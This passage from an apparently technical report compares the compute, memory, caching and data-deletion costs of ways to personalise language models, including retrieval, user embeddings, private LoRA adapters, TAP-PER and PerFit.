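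Systems that use a language model to organise their stored records can cost even more. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested two such systems with trained rules for managing memory. The systems used 168 million and 232 million tokens to build and maintain stores for 100 histories, or about two million tokens per history. Plain retrieval used no tokens for this step and answered more questions correctly (82% to 90%, against 78% and 79%).

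### Extra tokens in every request

The service pays for any text it adds to a prompt each time the model reads it, so this cost grows with use. Suppose each user sends ten requests a day and the service doesn't cache anything. At Cao and colleagues' reading speed, the extra work is:

| Method | Extra tokens | Extra time per request | GPU-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, short style instruction | 10 | 1 ms | 3 |
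| User embedding | 10 | 1 ms | 3 |
| Profile summary | 581 | 61 ms | 170 |
| Five retrieved records | 918 | 97 ms | 269 |

The figure for retrieved records comes from the tests in *Less Is Personal*, and those for embeddings and profile summaries come from PRISM-X. Retrieval would use about 11 GPUs all day, so in one day it would take far more GPU time than training the router did. Cutting the records to 510 tokens, the average that ENOUGH selected, would save about 120 GPU-hours a day.

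Retrieval also has to search the records. *RealMem* (2026) measured average search times from 0.013 to 1.26 seconds across four memory systems. Adding a new memory took 9 to 27 seconds, but a service can do that after answering the user.

A service could put the user's whole history in the prompt instead of searching it. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared this with a memory system that extracts facts from the history. For a history of 100,000 tokens, and including the savings from caching, the full prompt was cheaper for up to about ten turns, and the memory system was cheaper beyond that. The full prompt was much more accurate on two of the three benchmarks, but the memory system was competitive on the third, which was about users' personas.

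### Prompt caching

A language model computes vectors called keys and values for each token in a prompt and uses them to process later tokens. Prompt caching stores these vectors and reuses them when another request starts with the same text. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt. Depending on the model, caching cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. A personal assistant with a shorter system prompt would save less.

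The savings from caching also depend on the provider. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that identical workloads used about 2.0 million cached tokens per game with Anthropic, 1.3 million with Google and 0.13 million with OpenAI.

Prompt caching requires the reused text to match exactly from the first token, and providers typically set a minimum length of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Lumer and colleagues therefore recommend putting user-specific text at the end of the system prompt. A router's style instruction or a profile summary can go there. Retrieved records that change with every message should come later, after the conversation so far, or the model will have to reprocess the conversation each time.

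P-DPO puts the user embedding first, so the keys and values of every later token depend on it, and Mara and Idris can't share a cached system prompt. If that prompt has 2,000 tokens, the model may need 211 milliseconds to process it again when Mara starts a conversation, more than twice as long as it needs for five retrieved records. Putting the embedding after the system prompt would let users share the cache, but the developer should then train the model with that order too.

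### Serving different users together

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *InfiniLoRA* that a GPU generates answers efficiently only when it handles tens to hundreds of requests at once. Style instructions, soft prompts and retrieved text only change the model's input, so a GPU can process different users' requests in the same computation.

Private adapters make batching harder because the GPU can still run the base model for the whole batch, but has to compute each user's adapter separately. Each adapter must also be in GPU memory. With 100 GB set aside, a service could hold about 3,700 of the 27 MB adapters, enough for 0.4% of its users. The other adapters would have to be loaded on request, and those requests would have to wait if the memory was full.

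These waits can last hundreds of seconds. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each on Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, and at least 5% of requests waited that long for their first token when only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory. Their system, InfiniLoRA, runs the adapters on a separate server and handled about three times as many requests on average within strict time limits. The adapters in this report's example are about sixty times smaller, so the problem should be much milder.

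Retrieved text also takes up GPU memory. According to Chen and colleagues' figures, the keys and values for 918 tokens need about 0.14 GB on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five times as much as one of the small adapters. The service can free this memory after answering, but must set it aside for every request it is processing.

Adapters also prevent users from sharing a cached prompt, because the keys and values depend on the adapter (*ForkKV*, 2026). A service with 20 adapters can keep 20 cached copies of its system prompt, but keeping a million would be impractical. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that can reuse the base model's cache, but they have to be trained in that form.

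### TAP-PER and PerFit

Cao and colleagues' own method, TAP-PER, tries to avoid both long prompts and private adapters. They first train the language model on a task using all users' data, then freeze the model and train two soft prompts of eight tokens each. One, looked up by user ID as in P-DPO, represents lasting preferences. The other depends on the request and is computed from the user's whole history.

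To compute the second, a small network scores how relevant each past record is to the request. Record $j$, with score $s_j$, then gets a weight that falls as the record ages:

$$w_j \propto \frac{e^{s_j}}{(1+t_j)^{a}\,(1+n_j)^{b}}$$

Here $t_j$ is the time since the record and $n_j$ is its distance from the request, counted in records. Training sets the exponents $a$ and $b$. TAP-PER scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the record vectors. Another network turns that average into a soft prompt. TAP-PER adds the two soft prompts and places the result before the request. One shared LoRA adapter, trained at the same time, helps the model use the combined prompt.

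The next table compares TAP-PER with the best retrieval setting and the best version of OPPU, which trains a private adapter for each user. For product ratings, lower values are better.

| LaMP task | Test questions | Task training only | Retrieval | OPPU | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 123 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.715 | 0.732 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 6,033 | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.817 | 0.838 |
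| Film tags (accuracy) | 3,302 | 0.595 | 0.598 | 0.679 | 0.751 |
| Product ratings (average error) | 112 | 0.286 | 0.375 | 0.218 | 0.170 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 6,275 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.219 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 107 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.510 | 0.538 |

TAP-PER did best on all six tasks, but three of them had few test questions. On citations, it led OPPU by only two questions and P2P, which generates adapters from written profiles, by one. The film-tag result is much stronger evidence. The test users were among the most active in each dataset, with 56 to 960 records on average, so people with short histories may benefit less. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, retrieval beat TAP-PER on paper titles.

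Cao and colleagues report that TAP-PER needs 130 times fewer parameters per user than OPPU. This is correct for the looked-up soft prompt, which takes 66 KB, compared with 8.4 MB for an OPPU adapter. But TAP-PER also stores a vector for every past record. With 500 records, these vectors take 4.1 MB per user, so the total is about half of OPPU's. With 1,000 records, there is almost no saving. The paper gives the size of these vectors but leaves them out of the 130-fold comparison.

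The speed advantage is more convincing. Computing the history-dependent soft prompt took about 1 millisecond for 1,000 records. Updating a user's own soft prompt on 200 headline records took 19 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for an OPPU adapter. For a million such users, with one GPU per update, that is about 5,400 GPU-hours for the soft prompts and 21,000 for the OPPU adapters. A service can skip the update for new users and use only the history-dependent soft prompt. When Cao and colleagues tried this on people left out of the personalised training, accuracy on film tags was 62.7%, compared with 60.7% without personalisation.

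*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the size of private adaptations, but does so by adding a trained shift to the model's hidden states, the vectors passed from layer to layer. It learns one shift from all users and then a smaller one for each person. On film tags, it scored 63.0% against OPPU's 60.0%, although OPPU did slightly better on tweets.

Liu and colleagues report 92.3% fewer parameters than OPPU on average, and 17% to 36% less training time. Per-user parameters fell by 81% to 98%, leaving roughly 0.13 to 1.6 TB to store for a million users. The training times cover only the shared first stage, so we can't tell from them how long it takes to add a user.

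### Replacing the base model

Style instructions, profiles and raw records can be reused with a new base model, but adapter variants must be retrained. If the service also replaces its text encoder, it must re-encode all 500 million records in this example.

User embeddings need to be retrained or translated when the language model changes. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to translate soft prompts for a 1-billion-parameter model into ones for a 3-billion-parameter model. For 30,287 Amazon users, retraining every soft prompt took 24 hours. Training the translator on 2,000 of those users took 0.48 hours, and it could then translate the soft prompts of all the users. If retraining time grows in proportion to the number of users, retraining for a million would take about 790 hours, while the translator's training time need not grow.

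The translated soft prompts predicted ratings better than retrained ones, with a typical error of 0.91 stars instead of 0.94. But the translator was trained on all users' data for that comparison, so it must have saved less time. It also had 88 million parameters to train on the rating task, so some of the improvement may not have come from the old soft prompts.

A private adapter may not load on a new model, and one that loads can still lose accuracy. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) copied adapters for tagging films to an updated model with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the new model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. Their alternative trains a new adapter to match the old personalised model's answers to stored requests, so it doesn't need the user's original labels. Across three larger upgrades, accuracy was within 1.7 points of retraining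 with labels, though only 19 users took part. One migration took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of its battery.

### Deleting one user's data

Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data. Researchers are still studying how this right might apply to model weights, according to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026).

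If Mara leaves, the service can delete her label, vector, records or profile at once, but her data may also have influenced components shared with other users. For a router, the developer can remove her from the training set and retrain in about an hour, reusing the existing responses for everyone else. With P-DPO, deleting her weights leaves her influence on the shared components and the LoRA adapter, so removing it completely means retraining them. TAP-PER's shared networks and any retriever trained on her records would also need retraining.

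*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) keeps everything learned from a user in a separate folder of 2 to 5 MB, so deleting a user's data means removing files rather than retraining. A service with user embeddings could get most of this benefit by training the shared parts on a limited group of volunteers, then freezing those parts and fitting only a vector for each remaining user. It would then need to retrain only when a volunteer requests deletion.

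### Adding a variant

Retrieval and user embeddings don't require adding a model variant to support a new preference. However, a P-DPO model, which uses user embeddings, may still need new preference pairs and another training run if its training data didn't include that preference.

When a developer adds an option to a router, the existing labels cover only the old options. Adding an eleventh style axis to Spohn and colleagues' router would require generating and scoring two more responses for each of the 4,000 training users, 8,000 in total, and retraining the router with 22 possible labels. The developer can reuse the original 80,000 responses if their scores are still on file. If the new variant is an adapter, it also needs its own training run, and PALM is designed to limit this kind of training.
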